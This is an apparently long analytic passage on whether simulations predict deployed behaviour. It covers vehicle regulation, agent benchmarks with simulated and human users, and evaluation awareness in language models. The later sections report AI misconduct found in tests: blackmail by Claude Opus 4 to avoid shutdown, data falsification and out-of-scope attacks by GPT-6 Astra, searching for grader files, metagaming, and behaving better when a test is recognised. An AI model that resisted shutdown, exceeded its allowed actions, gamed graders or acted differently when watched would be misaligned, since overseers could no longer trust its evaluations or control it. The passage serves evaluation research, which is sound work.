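The regulation also requires the manufacturer to show every year that the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before they went on sale. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation's rules for automated parking but not its requirements for simulation.

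The EU text distinguishes closed-loop tests, in which simulated traffic responds to the car, from open-loop tests, in which the car reacts to a recording. OpenAI's deployment simulation is mostly open-loop in this sense because it stops after one reply, while Riley's test calls are closed-loop.

The United Nations has drawn up similar rules for use worldwide. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China, the EU, the United States and nine other parties voted on June 24, 2026 to establish a global technical regulation on automated driving. Each party puts the regulation into effect through its own rules, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A parallel regulation, No. 185, is part of an agreement under which countries recognize one another's approvals. Under a United Nations notice (2026), No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of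 the parties object within six months of July 30, 2026.

The new rules require manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A late change to the text also requires them to document the scope of each simulation and identify its limitations, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

### Injecting known faults

Matched trials need access to the real setting, and for a bank's agent that could mean risking real accounts. A cheaper substitute is fault injection, in which testers deliberately add the kinds of trouble that occur in use to a clean simulation. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, did this with 199 short tool-calling tasks and 22 types of disturbance. They linked each type to a published study or to a problem that software developers had reported on GitHub. They tested 21 models:

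| Kind of disturbance | Example | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The user's request contains typos | Under 5 points |
| Action | A second tool has the same name but the wrong inputs | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | A tool's name or description misleads the model about its speed or cost | About 40 points |
| Transition | The first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout | About 30 points |

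A developer who tested only for typos would have concluded that these models were robust. Larger models did not reliably do better. After tool errors, accuracy fell by 30 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of LoopTool and by 40 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. When one small model failed after a tool error, it made a wrong call in 53 percent of cases and made no further call in nearly all the rest. The largest open model tested had 32 billion parameters and the only closed model was OpenAI's o4-mini, so the drops may differ in size for the leading models of late 2026.

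Zhou and colleagues injected an error into every trial of the transition type, so these figures also don't measure how often agents fail in use. If timeouts affect one call in 1,000 and each lowers accuracy by 30 points, they lower overall accuracy by only 0.03 points. A developer needs records from real use to know how common each fault is. The tasks also have only one request from the user, so the models could not ask what the user meant. The typos came from a language model rather than real people.

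Fault injection covers only the faults that its designers chose. All six tool errors in *AgentRobustBench* produce an error message, but in the smart-home trials, Zhan and colleagues found faults that produce none. In the first home, the software kept reporting a television's old state for at least 160 seconds after it had come on, and opening and closing a door 20 times produced 85 recorded changes instead of 40. In the second, some devices reported a new state up to half a second before they had changed. An agent that recovers from every timeout in the benchmark could still act on a false report from a tool that returns no error.

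The right response to a fault can also depend on details that the designers left out. *AgentRobustBench* gives full credit to a model that repeats the correct call after a timeout. If a bank transfer had gone through just before the timeout, repeating the call would send the money twice.

Training a model on some faults helps it handle others, but less than training it on those other faults directly. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on observation and action disturbances, then tested it on misleading tool descriptions, which were not in its training data. Its accuracy was 23.0 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for a model trained without disturbances. When they included misleading descriptions in a training set of the same size, accuracy rose to 30.3 percent.

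## Trials that replace simulated users with people

German energy ratings assume that a household keeps its home at 19°C and replaces 70 percent of the indoor air every hour. Sunikka-Blank and Galvin (2012), in *Introducing the prebound effect*, compared these ratings with measured energy use for heating and hot water in about 3,400 German homes. On average, the homes used 30 percent less than calculated.

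The shortfall was larger in less efficient homes. It was about 17 percent in homes with a calculated use of 150 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year, 40 percent at 300 and nearly 60 percent at 500. Very efficient homes tended to use more than calculated, as in the Swiss certificate data. Sunikka-Blank and Galvin describe the pattern with a curve,

*P* = 100 × [1.2 − 1.3/(1 + *R*/500)]

where *R* is the calculated use and *P* is the percentage by which measured use falls short of it. An average German home has an *R* of 225 and, by this curve, actually uses about 157. If a retrofit lowered *R* to 50, actual use would fall to about 49. The household would save 108 units instead of the calculated 175, a shortfall like that in the Swiss renovations. This assumes that the household would then behave like people who already live in efficient homes, which a comparison of different homes can't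 show.

### How much occupants explain

Sunikka-Blank and Galvin think at least part of the shortfall comes from thrift, such as heating fewer rooms in a leaky house. But they had no measurements of what the occupants did, and they acknowledge that wrong assumptions in the calculation could also contribute. For instance, if the calculation overestimates heat loss through old walls, the worst-rated homes will show the largest shortfall even if everyone heats their home in the same way.

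Van den Brom (2018) notes that many researchers and policymakers nevertheless assume that occupants are mainly responsible when retrofits save less than expected. Mahdavi and Berger object that the evidence is weak. They and a colleague reviewed 51 studies, 98 percent of which named occupants' behavior as the main contributor to the energy performance gap, but only three had high-quality evidence. Those three also reported smaller gaps than the rest.

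Hansen and Gram-Hanssen (2023), in *Over- and underconsumption of residential heating*, cite earlier estimates that occupants' habits and the building explain equal shares of the variation in heating between homes. But habits could explain why one home uses twice as much energy as an identical one next door without explaining why calculated energy use is too high on average.

Mahdavi and Berger doubt that a randomized trial could settle the question, because it is unclear how anyone would operate the buildings in the control group. Agent tests avoid this problem because researchers can keep the agent, the task and the database the same and replace only the simulated user with a person. Two teams have done this with the same benchmark.

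### How τ-bench works

τ-bench tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task has a database, a policy for the agent to follow and written instructions for the customer. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest one available, get the difference on a gift card and find out how much it is.

The agent normally talks with a simulated user and uses tools to look up and change records. A program then checks whether the database exactly matches the one final state that the benchmark counts as correct, and searches the agent's replies for any required information, such as the size of a refund. The agent must pass both checks.

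### The same agent with people and with 31 language models

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three people attempted each task. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, and its success rate reached 77.8 percent with some of them. Its failure rate with people, 36.4 percent, was about 1.6 times the 22.2 percent in those simulations.

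People and simulated users also wrote differently:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account, so the participant had to try again, and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, answered the question in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

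When an agent found the wrong flight booking, the participant repeated "Wrong reservation" without further explanation. GPT-4o apologized for not knowing the right booking, then told the agent to add three bags to the one it had found.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents. This is a plausible explanation for the higher success rates, but they did not vary one behavior at a time to see which ones matter. Their word counts also cover all of a customer's messages, not only those that follow a mistake by the agent, so they are weak evidence of how people react to mistakes.

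Other researchers had trained four of the models to imitate people or users, and the agent succeeded less often with these four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

### Similar behavior and similar results

To compare success rates in more detail, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty. If group *b* contains a share *w* of the tasks, and the agent's success rate in it is *s* with a simulated user and *h* with people, the average gap is

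Σ *w*ᵦ |*s*ᵦ − *h*ᵦ|

The bars stand for absolute values, so overestimates and underestimates can't cancel. The gap was 17.2 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 9.6 for GPT-4o. When the researchers compared groups of people with one another, the gap was still 8.1 points, partly because of chance.

Zhou and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100 that combines this gap with four measures of behavior and one of survey answers. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for groups of people. More capable models did not reliably score higher. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, while Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

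Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lower scores, 60.3, yet its average gap in success rates was 8.1 points, the same as the gap between groups of people. A simulated user can therefore behave quite unlike a person and still produce similar success rates. A developer who wants to forecast a success rate should check the simulated rate directly instead of judging its accuracy by how natural the conversations look.

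### Disagreement between customers and the automatic check

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that automatic scoring marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it marked as passes. They were therefore about as likely to report success after an automatic failure as after a pass.

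The check may have been wrong about some of that 70.6 percent of reported failures, because it accepts only one final state and could reject another reasonable solution. But customers can also be wrong, because they can't see the database. If the agent put the refund for the lamp on a credit card but said it had gone to the gift card, the customer would probably call the task a success. The bank in the Riley example would need to know both whether its records are right and whether its customers are satisfied, because neither implies the other.

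A simulated user could also fill in the survey, but its answers would be a poor substitute for people's. On a three-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did, but it rated task completion slightly lower.

A 2025 audit by Zhu and colleagues found problems with the benchmark's tasks and scoring. Zhou and colleagues point out that people and simulated users faced the same tasks, so these problems affect both success rates, though perhaps not equally. If people choose valid alternatives more often than simulated users do, a check that rejects those alternatives will understate the agent's success rate more with people.

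### Success by difficulty and dialect

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used GPT-4o as the agent and first changed only the model that played the customer. On the 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate was:

| Simulated user | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

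The largest difference is almost 9 points, while repeated runs with the same simulated user had a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points. A developer who changed the simulated user between two versions of an agent could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent. The researchers can't say how much of the difference comes from Sonnet 4.5's greater ability and how much from its possible exposure to the tasks in training.

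They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four of 18 shop tasks. To choose the tasks, they had run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks for each number of runs in which the agent succeeded, from zero to five.

With American participants, the agent succeeded on 30.8 percent of the tasks it had never completed in simulation. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

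The result for the hardest tasks is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose those tasks because agents failed them in simulation. An agent that completes a task 20 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of failing all five runs, which gives it a simulated success rate of 0 percent. Any later success will then make the simulation appear to have underestimated the agent, even if the later runs use the same simulated user. This selection effect doesn't explain the overestimate on moderate tasks, but that result depends on only three tasks.

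How well the simulation matched people also varied between groups:

| Participants | Success with people | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

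The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1 against 33.4 percent), although only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. All the speakers of Standard American English were White and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the study can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

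Over all 18 tasks, the simulated success rate was 50.0 percent, almost exactly the rate for speakers of Standard American English. The overall rates matched because errors in opposite directions canceled out, but the average gap between simulated and human rates for these speakers was 11.7 points.

### Why the two studies differ

Zhou and colleagues found that simulation mostly inflated success, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. Much of this difference comes from how the two groups report their results. Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 45.2 percent across all American participants, so their simulation was also too optimistic overall. The underestimates appeared only when they divided the tasks by difficulty, and their choice of tasks made the simulation almost certain to underestimate success on the hardest ones.

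The results also depend on which model simulates the user. The 77.8 percent in Zhou and colleagues' study is the highest rate for any of the 31 models, but Seshadri and colleagues compared people only with GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, the average gap was 9.6 points in Zhou and colleagues' study and 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English in Seshadri and colleagues' study. These figures are fairly close, though the studies used different agents and groups of tasks.

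Differences between the tasks may explain some of the remaining gap. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality traits from the instructions and gave every participant an opening line with the email address that identified their account. Zhou and colleagues' participants had to identify themselves in their own words, which the customer with the air purifier had trouble doing. This requirement probably made Zhou and colleagues' tasks harder for people than for language models.

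Neither study shows how much the agent matters. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and got a similar ranking of five simulated users, but no people talked to that agent. To find out, researchers would have to test both agents on the same tasks with the same kinds of participants.

### People who were playing a part

The participants in both studies were acting out instructions. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who had caused the failure:

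| Cause of failure | With simulated users | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's mistakes and overlook misunderstandings with customers. But some of those misunderstandings may occur because participants are playing a role. In one task, the participant has to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but only the thermostat if no keyboard meets three conditions. A participant might forget a condition, whereas a real customer would know which keyboard they wanted. If role-play does cause some of the misunderstandings, agents would do better with real customers than with these participants, and the simulations were less optimistic than they appear.

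Other differences could have the opposite effect. Real customers may be angrier when their own money is at stake, or ask for something that no instruction mentions. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the role and answered the survey with reasonable care. Real customers can be careless too, so this screening may have raised the success rate with people.

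### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the differences they had found by changing the simulated user's instructions. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
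| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Average gap in success rates | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| Overall index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

GPT-5-mini became less polite and disclosed less information at the start, as intended. But it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than before. Its overall index fell, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from the agent's success rates with people. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might still work.

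Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o, which played the simulated user, to use polite expressions no more than once or twice in a conversation. The average gap between simulated and real users shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 points for Indian participants, but grew by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a local name and city moved it 7.9 points closer to Indian participants but 8.6 points further from Kenyan ones. One set of instructions is therefore unlikely to suit every group of customers.

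Training on human conversations has had better results. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters on conversations between people and chatbots, some of which included the users' own explanations of why they had written each message. They also rewarded it for reproducing 13 common habits, such as changing requirements partway through or not cooperating with a request for clarification. They then compared it with people on τ-bench:

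| User | Average gap in success rates | Index without survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| MIMESIS-9B | 6.9 points | 80.2 |
| Osim-8B, an earlier trained model | 13.5 points | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.8 points | 76.7 |
| People compared with other people | 8.1 points | 91.8 |

MIMESIS matched people's success rates about as closely as one group of people matched another, although its writing style was still far from theirs. But the comparison may be flawed. Phan and colleagues say that GPT-5.5 was the agent, yet they report a 63.6 percent success rate with people, exactly what Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused those earlier results, the simulated and human trials had different agents. A stronger agent could then compensate for a simulated user that is harder to serve than a person, making the gap look smaller than it is.

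Other recent work also favors training over prompting. According to *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), models with at most a billion parameters imitated customers well after training on real customer conversations, while prompted models such as GPT-4o-mini scored very low on realism. However, some of the human judges were not experts in technical support and may have overlooked unrealistic problems. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that real conversations still scored well above those from every simulated user on its measures of quality and coverage, even though the researchers had trained their new model to do well on those measures.

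### Testing the measures of realism

The measures can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) spoiled a simulated user in ten ways, such as giving it the wrong goal, making it stop early, or telling it to accept broken work or favor one agent. They checked whether published measures gave the spoiled versions lower scores. The behavioral index from the τ-bench study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none of the ten faults, and three other sets of measures detected five or six each. All four missed the favoritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

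Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also propose their own measures, which detected all ten faults. This was a favorable test, because they designed both the faults and the measures. Even so, some of their measures gave the simulated user a better score for stopping early. It normally wrote more messages than real users did, so stopping early made its conversations closer in length to theirs.

The main comparison used 351 sessions in which people had worked with agents on their own projects, such as web apps and games, rather than acting out assigned roles. These people had talked only to the original agents. Six simulated users then replayed the sessions with other agents. The simulated user whose ranking of the agents came closest to that of real users was not the one that behaved most like them.

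Comparing individual sessions is a more direct check. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) gives a simulated user the task from a completed human session and checks whether the agent succeeds or fails as it did with the person. When both attempts fail, the paper also compares the causes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest a cheaper procedure for routine use. Developers would compare agents on many tasks with simulated users, then have people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from every domain. They would report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

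## Tests of whether a model can tell simulation from deployment

An agent that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real customers. More realistic simulated users remove one clue, but the agent could still recognize the test from a fictional company, a nearly empty database or a task that reads like an exam question.

### Why more trials do not remove the bias

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of the situations it takes to be real and a share *q* of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes a share *a* of the tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of

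*aq* + (1 − *a*)*p*

If *p* is 1 percent, *q* is zero and *a* is 90 percent, the measured rate is 0.1 percent. But if the agent takes every real conversation to be real, it will fail 1 percent of the time after release, ten times the measured rate. Running more trials would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. In a million trials, the developer would count about 1,000 failures and put the rate between 0.094 and 0.106 percent with 95 percent confidence.

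The bias can also make an agent look worse in a test than it is. OpenAI points out in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that a model may act carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. In that case *q* is larger than *p*.

A model that can tell simulation from deployment may behave differently in each. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent, because their software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

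### Detection, stated awareness and behavior

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, each with its own blind spot:

| Measurement | Procedure | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test | The agent may never consider the question while it works |
| Stated awareness | Search the agent's reasoning for remarks that it is in a test | The agent may recognize a test without mentioning it |
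| Effect on behavior | Change what the agent believes and compare its actions | The change may affect more than the belief |

In an early study, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which ones came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

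*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares internal signs that a model recognizes a test, stated awareness of being tested, and effects on behavior in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, and finds that the three did not go together. In the Olmo models, which the researchers could examine at every stage of training, an internal signal that distinguishes tests was present before any fine-tuning. It grew during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and then leveled off. But artificially strengthening or weakening the signal had a larger effect on behavior after each stage. Later training could therefore increase the effect of recognition on behavior without making recognition easier to detect.

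Stated awareness is the easiest sign to count in an agent's own runs, but a change in it is hard to interpret. A new model that mentions tests less often than the old one may recognize fewer of them, or it may recognize just as many and say so less often.

OpenAI also tracks a broader category called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. A model can do this without concluding that it is being tested, since models are also monitored in real use. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI found more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning than in GPT-5.5's, both in tests and in training. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning as training continues.

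### OpenAI's comparison for GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues used detection, stated awareness and metagaming to find out whether deployment simulation looks like a test to a model. They compared three kinds of transcript: real GPT-5.2 conversations, replays in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new final reply, and traditional tests. The traditional tests included a mathematics exam, coding benchmarks and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme or cheat. For detection, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and classified it as real or a test.

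| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5.38% | 14% at most | 98.9–100% |
| Stated awareness | 0.018% | 0.05% at most | 1.2–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.31% at most | 0.84–76% |

*The limits for replayed conversations follow from Williams and colleagues' statement that every rate was within 2.6× of the real one. The range for stated awareness covers only tests of alignment; the researchers found none in tests of capability.*

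The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Replaying real conversations evidently removes most of the clues that identify traditional tests.

In this comparison, however, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations and might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The GPT-5.4 forecast provides some reassurance, because when GPT-5.4 replied to GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use. Such small rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. For GPT-5.2's real conversations, Williams and colleagues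 report 18 per 100,000 in one analysis and 10.3 in another.

### Why similar detection rates do not prove similar behavior

GPT-5.2's replays of its own conversations did not look like tests, yet they underestimated its rate of harassment by a third. A difference in software or instructions can change how a model behaves without making the simulation look like a test.

An average detection rate can also barely change when an agent recognizes the few simulated conversations that matter most. Suppose that in deployment, one conversation in 1,000 gives an agent access to a payment tool, and the agent misuses it in 10 percent of those. In simulation, the tool returns odd results, so the agent recognizes all of these conversations as tests and never misuses the tool. The overall detection rate would rise only from about 5.4 to 5.5 percent, but predicted misuse would fall from 10 per 100,000 conversations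 to zero.

To find such a case, a developer would have to compare detection rates separately for each kind of tool and each level of risk. Even equal rates within every group would be incomplete evidence, because the detector reads the transcript after the agent has finished and may miss something the agent noticed.

### Correlations between belief and misconduct

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models worked as an email agent at a fictional company. The agent learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to state whether it thought the scenario was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5 percent of the runs where it said the scenario was a test.

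The difference is large, but the belief may not have caused it. Every run used the same scenario, so something else must have varied between runs, and it could have affected both the belief and the blackmail. For example, the model might have reasoned more carefully in some runs, leading it both to notice that the story was contrived and to reject blackmail.

Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, found low rates of it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not rule out that the model's awareness of the tests was partly responsible, as Nolan reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

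OpenAI tries to identify a closer link, which it calls oversight gaming. It uses a monitor to look for runs in which a model reasons about graders or monitors and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to measure. OpenAI acknowledges that this method cannot establish a cause either, because it depends on interpreting what the model wrote.

### Experiments that change the belief

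A stronger test changes the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the task the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025), describes such an experiment. Covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers removed evaluation awareness and less common when they inserted it. This supports the worry that models look safer than they are when they recognize a test. The size of the effect may differ for other models and tests, so the experiment does not give developers a correction they could apply to them.

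Hobbhahn also reports that stated awareness rose from 1 or 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Some models reasoned about what the grader would reward and searched for files with names like "grader.py". A developer can remove such a file from the test, but the models would still tend to look for one.

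Researchers can also study a model that they have deliberately given a trait, called a model organism. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one that tends to output a particular marker when its situation looks like a test. The researchers added one of three statements to its instructions:

| Added statement | Effect on the marker |
|---|---|
| This is an evaluation | More frequent |
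| This is not an evaluation | Close to zero |
| This is a deployment | A much weaker reduction |

The researchers suggest that the third statement had less effect because a model can be in deployment and under evaluation at the same time. So a developer can't assume that an agent told that the setting is live will behave as it would in real use. The model organism shows that recognizing the setting can control a model's behavior, but because the researchers built it to respond this way, it isn't evidence of how often ordinary models do so.

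Recognizing a test need not lead a model to hide bad behavior. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models may misbehave in tests partly to meet what researchers seem to expect. The paper uses activation steering, which changes a model's internal state *h* to

*h* + *λv*

where *v* is a direction associated with some trait and *λ* is the strength of the push. In OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b, directions associated with sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as directions associated with scheming. Fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic also made them better at picking up signs of a test. If a model misbehaves because a test seems to call for it, the test will overestimate how often the model misbehaves in real use.

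### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Apollo spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in six environments. At the second-highest level of reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent.

In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Suppose this difference arose only because Astra never falsified data when it recognized the test, and otherwise did so as often as Sol. Astra would then have recognized the test in 99.5 percent of runs, because 0.5 percent of 36 percent is about 0.17 percent. That is far above the rate at which it mentioned being tested, so either Astra is more honest than Sol in this task or it recognized nearly every test and often did not mention it. Apollo could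 not confidently tell which was true, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

The UK government's AI Security Institute faced the opposite problem, because Astra misbehaved in its test. The institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in which language models simulated every tool and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited using it.

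Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks its environment is simulated is still dangerous if it can mistake a real environment for a simulated one. The institute was running further experiments on how much Astra's belief that it is in a simulation affects its actions.

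According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that because these signs increased, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

Two models with the same test score can fail at different rates in situations they take to be real, if recognizing a test changes how they behave. Suppose both models fail in 1 percent of tests and never fail when they recognize one. If the older model recognizes 40 percent of tests, it fails in 1/0.6, or about 1.7 percent, of the situations it takes to be real. If the newer model recognizes 50 percent, it fails in 2 percent of them. But if recognition has no effect on either model, equal scores mean equal failure rates. More stated awareness therefore makes the scores harder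 to interpret, but it doesn't show that the newer model is worse.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replaying a chat is easier than replaying the work of a coding agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, servers and databases, and a developer can't let an unreleased model change the live ones just to see what it would do. Williams and colleagues therefore built a tool simulator for OpenAI's Codex and gave it four aids:

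- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any temporary fault. If the call is only similar, the simulator can adapt the old result.
- **A copy of the code.** The simulator has the files as they were at the time and can run commands on them, as long as the commands need no network or other outside system.
- **A database of past calls.** The simulator can look up what a tool usually returns.
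- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up current information but cannot change anything.

Reproducing the old faults matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior. A simulator in which every call succeeded would leave out some of the situations a developer most needs to test.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge, a version of GPT-5.4, the shared opening of a task and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated. The judge had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Each aid tested separately improved the result, and the improvements appeared to add up.

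The near-perfect score comes from one judge, GPT-5.4, which also served as the tool simulator, so the judge and simulator may have had the same blind spots. The researchers improved the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, which made the test harder but also fitted the simulator to this particular judge. An average near 50 percent can also hide large differences between tasks. If the judge picked the simulated run in 20 percent of tasks that use the network and 80 percent of those that don't, and the two kinds were equally common, the average would be exactly 50 percent even though the simulated network was easy to recognize.

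OpenAI has since used a similar simulator to forecast GPT-6 Astra's behavior as a coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 percent of the time. The judge and the tasks had also changed, so the difference between the two percentages does not show that the simulator got worse.

Astra's reasoning suggests a larger difference between the simulation and real use. Astra mentioned an evaluation in 9.6 percent of simulated runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6 percent more informative, because several models produced the original traffic and Astra may mention evaluations more often than they do. That is a fair objection to comparing 9.6 with 0.76 percent. But the judge was a different model, and its failure to spot a simulation does not show that Astra also failed.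 Metagaming was almost equally common in simulation and in real use, which supports OpenAI's view. A direct comparison would need data on how often Astra mentions an evaluation in real Codex work after release.

Stated awareness of being evaluated is unlikely to explain the forecast that Astra would misbehave less than Sol. In the simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73. Astra mentioned an evaluation in 9.6 percent of its runs. If recognizing the evaluation prevented every serious failure in those runs, and Astra would otherwise have failed in them as often as in the rest, correcting for this would raise its count only to about 38. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol. Neither calculation can correct for cases where Astra recognized an evaluation without mentioning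 it.

### Convincing results with the wrong consequences

A judge can find a simulated run convincing even if the agent's actions would have had different results in reality. The driving model Vista similarly produced more realistic video than Epona but followed fewer commands. The tool simulator can observe the real consequences of commands that run on the copied code, but it has to invent the consequences of actions that change an outside service, because read-only access can't show what a change would have done. The original run also helps the simulator less when the new model takes a different path from the old one.

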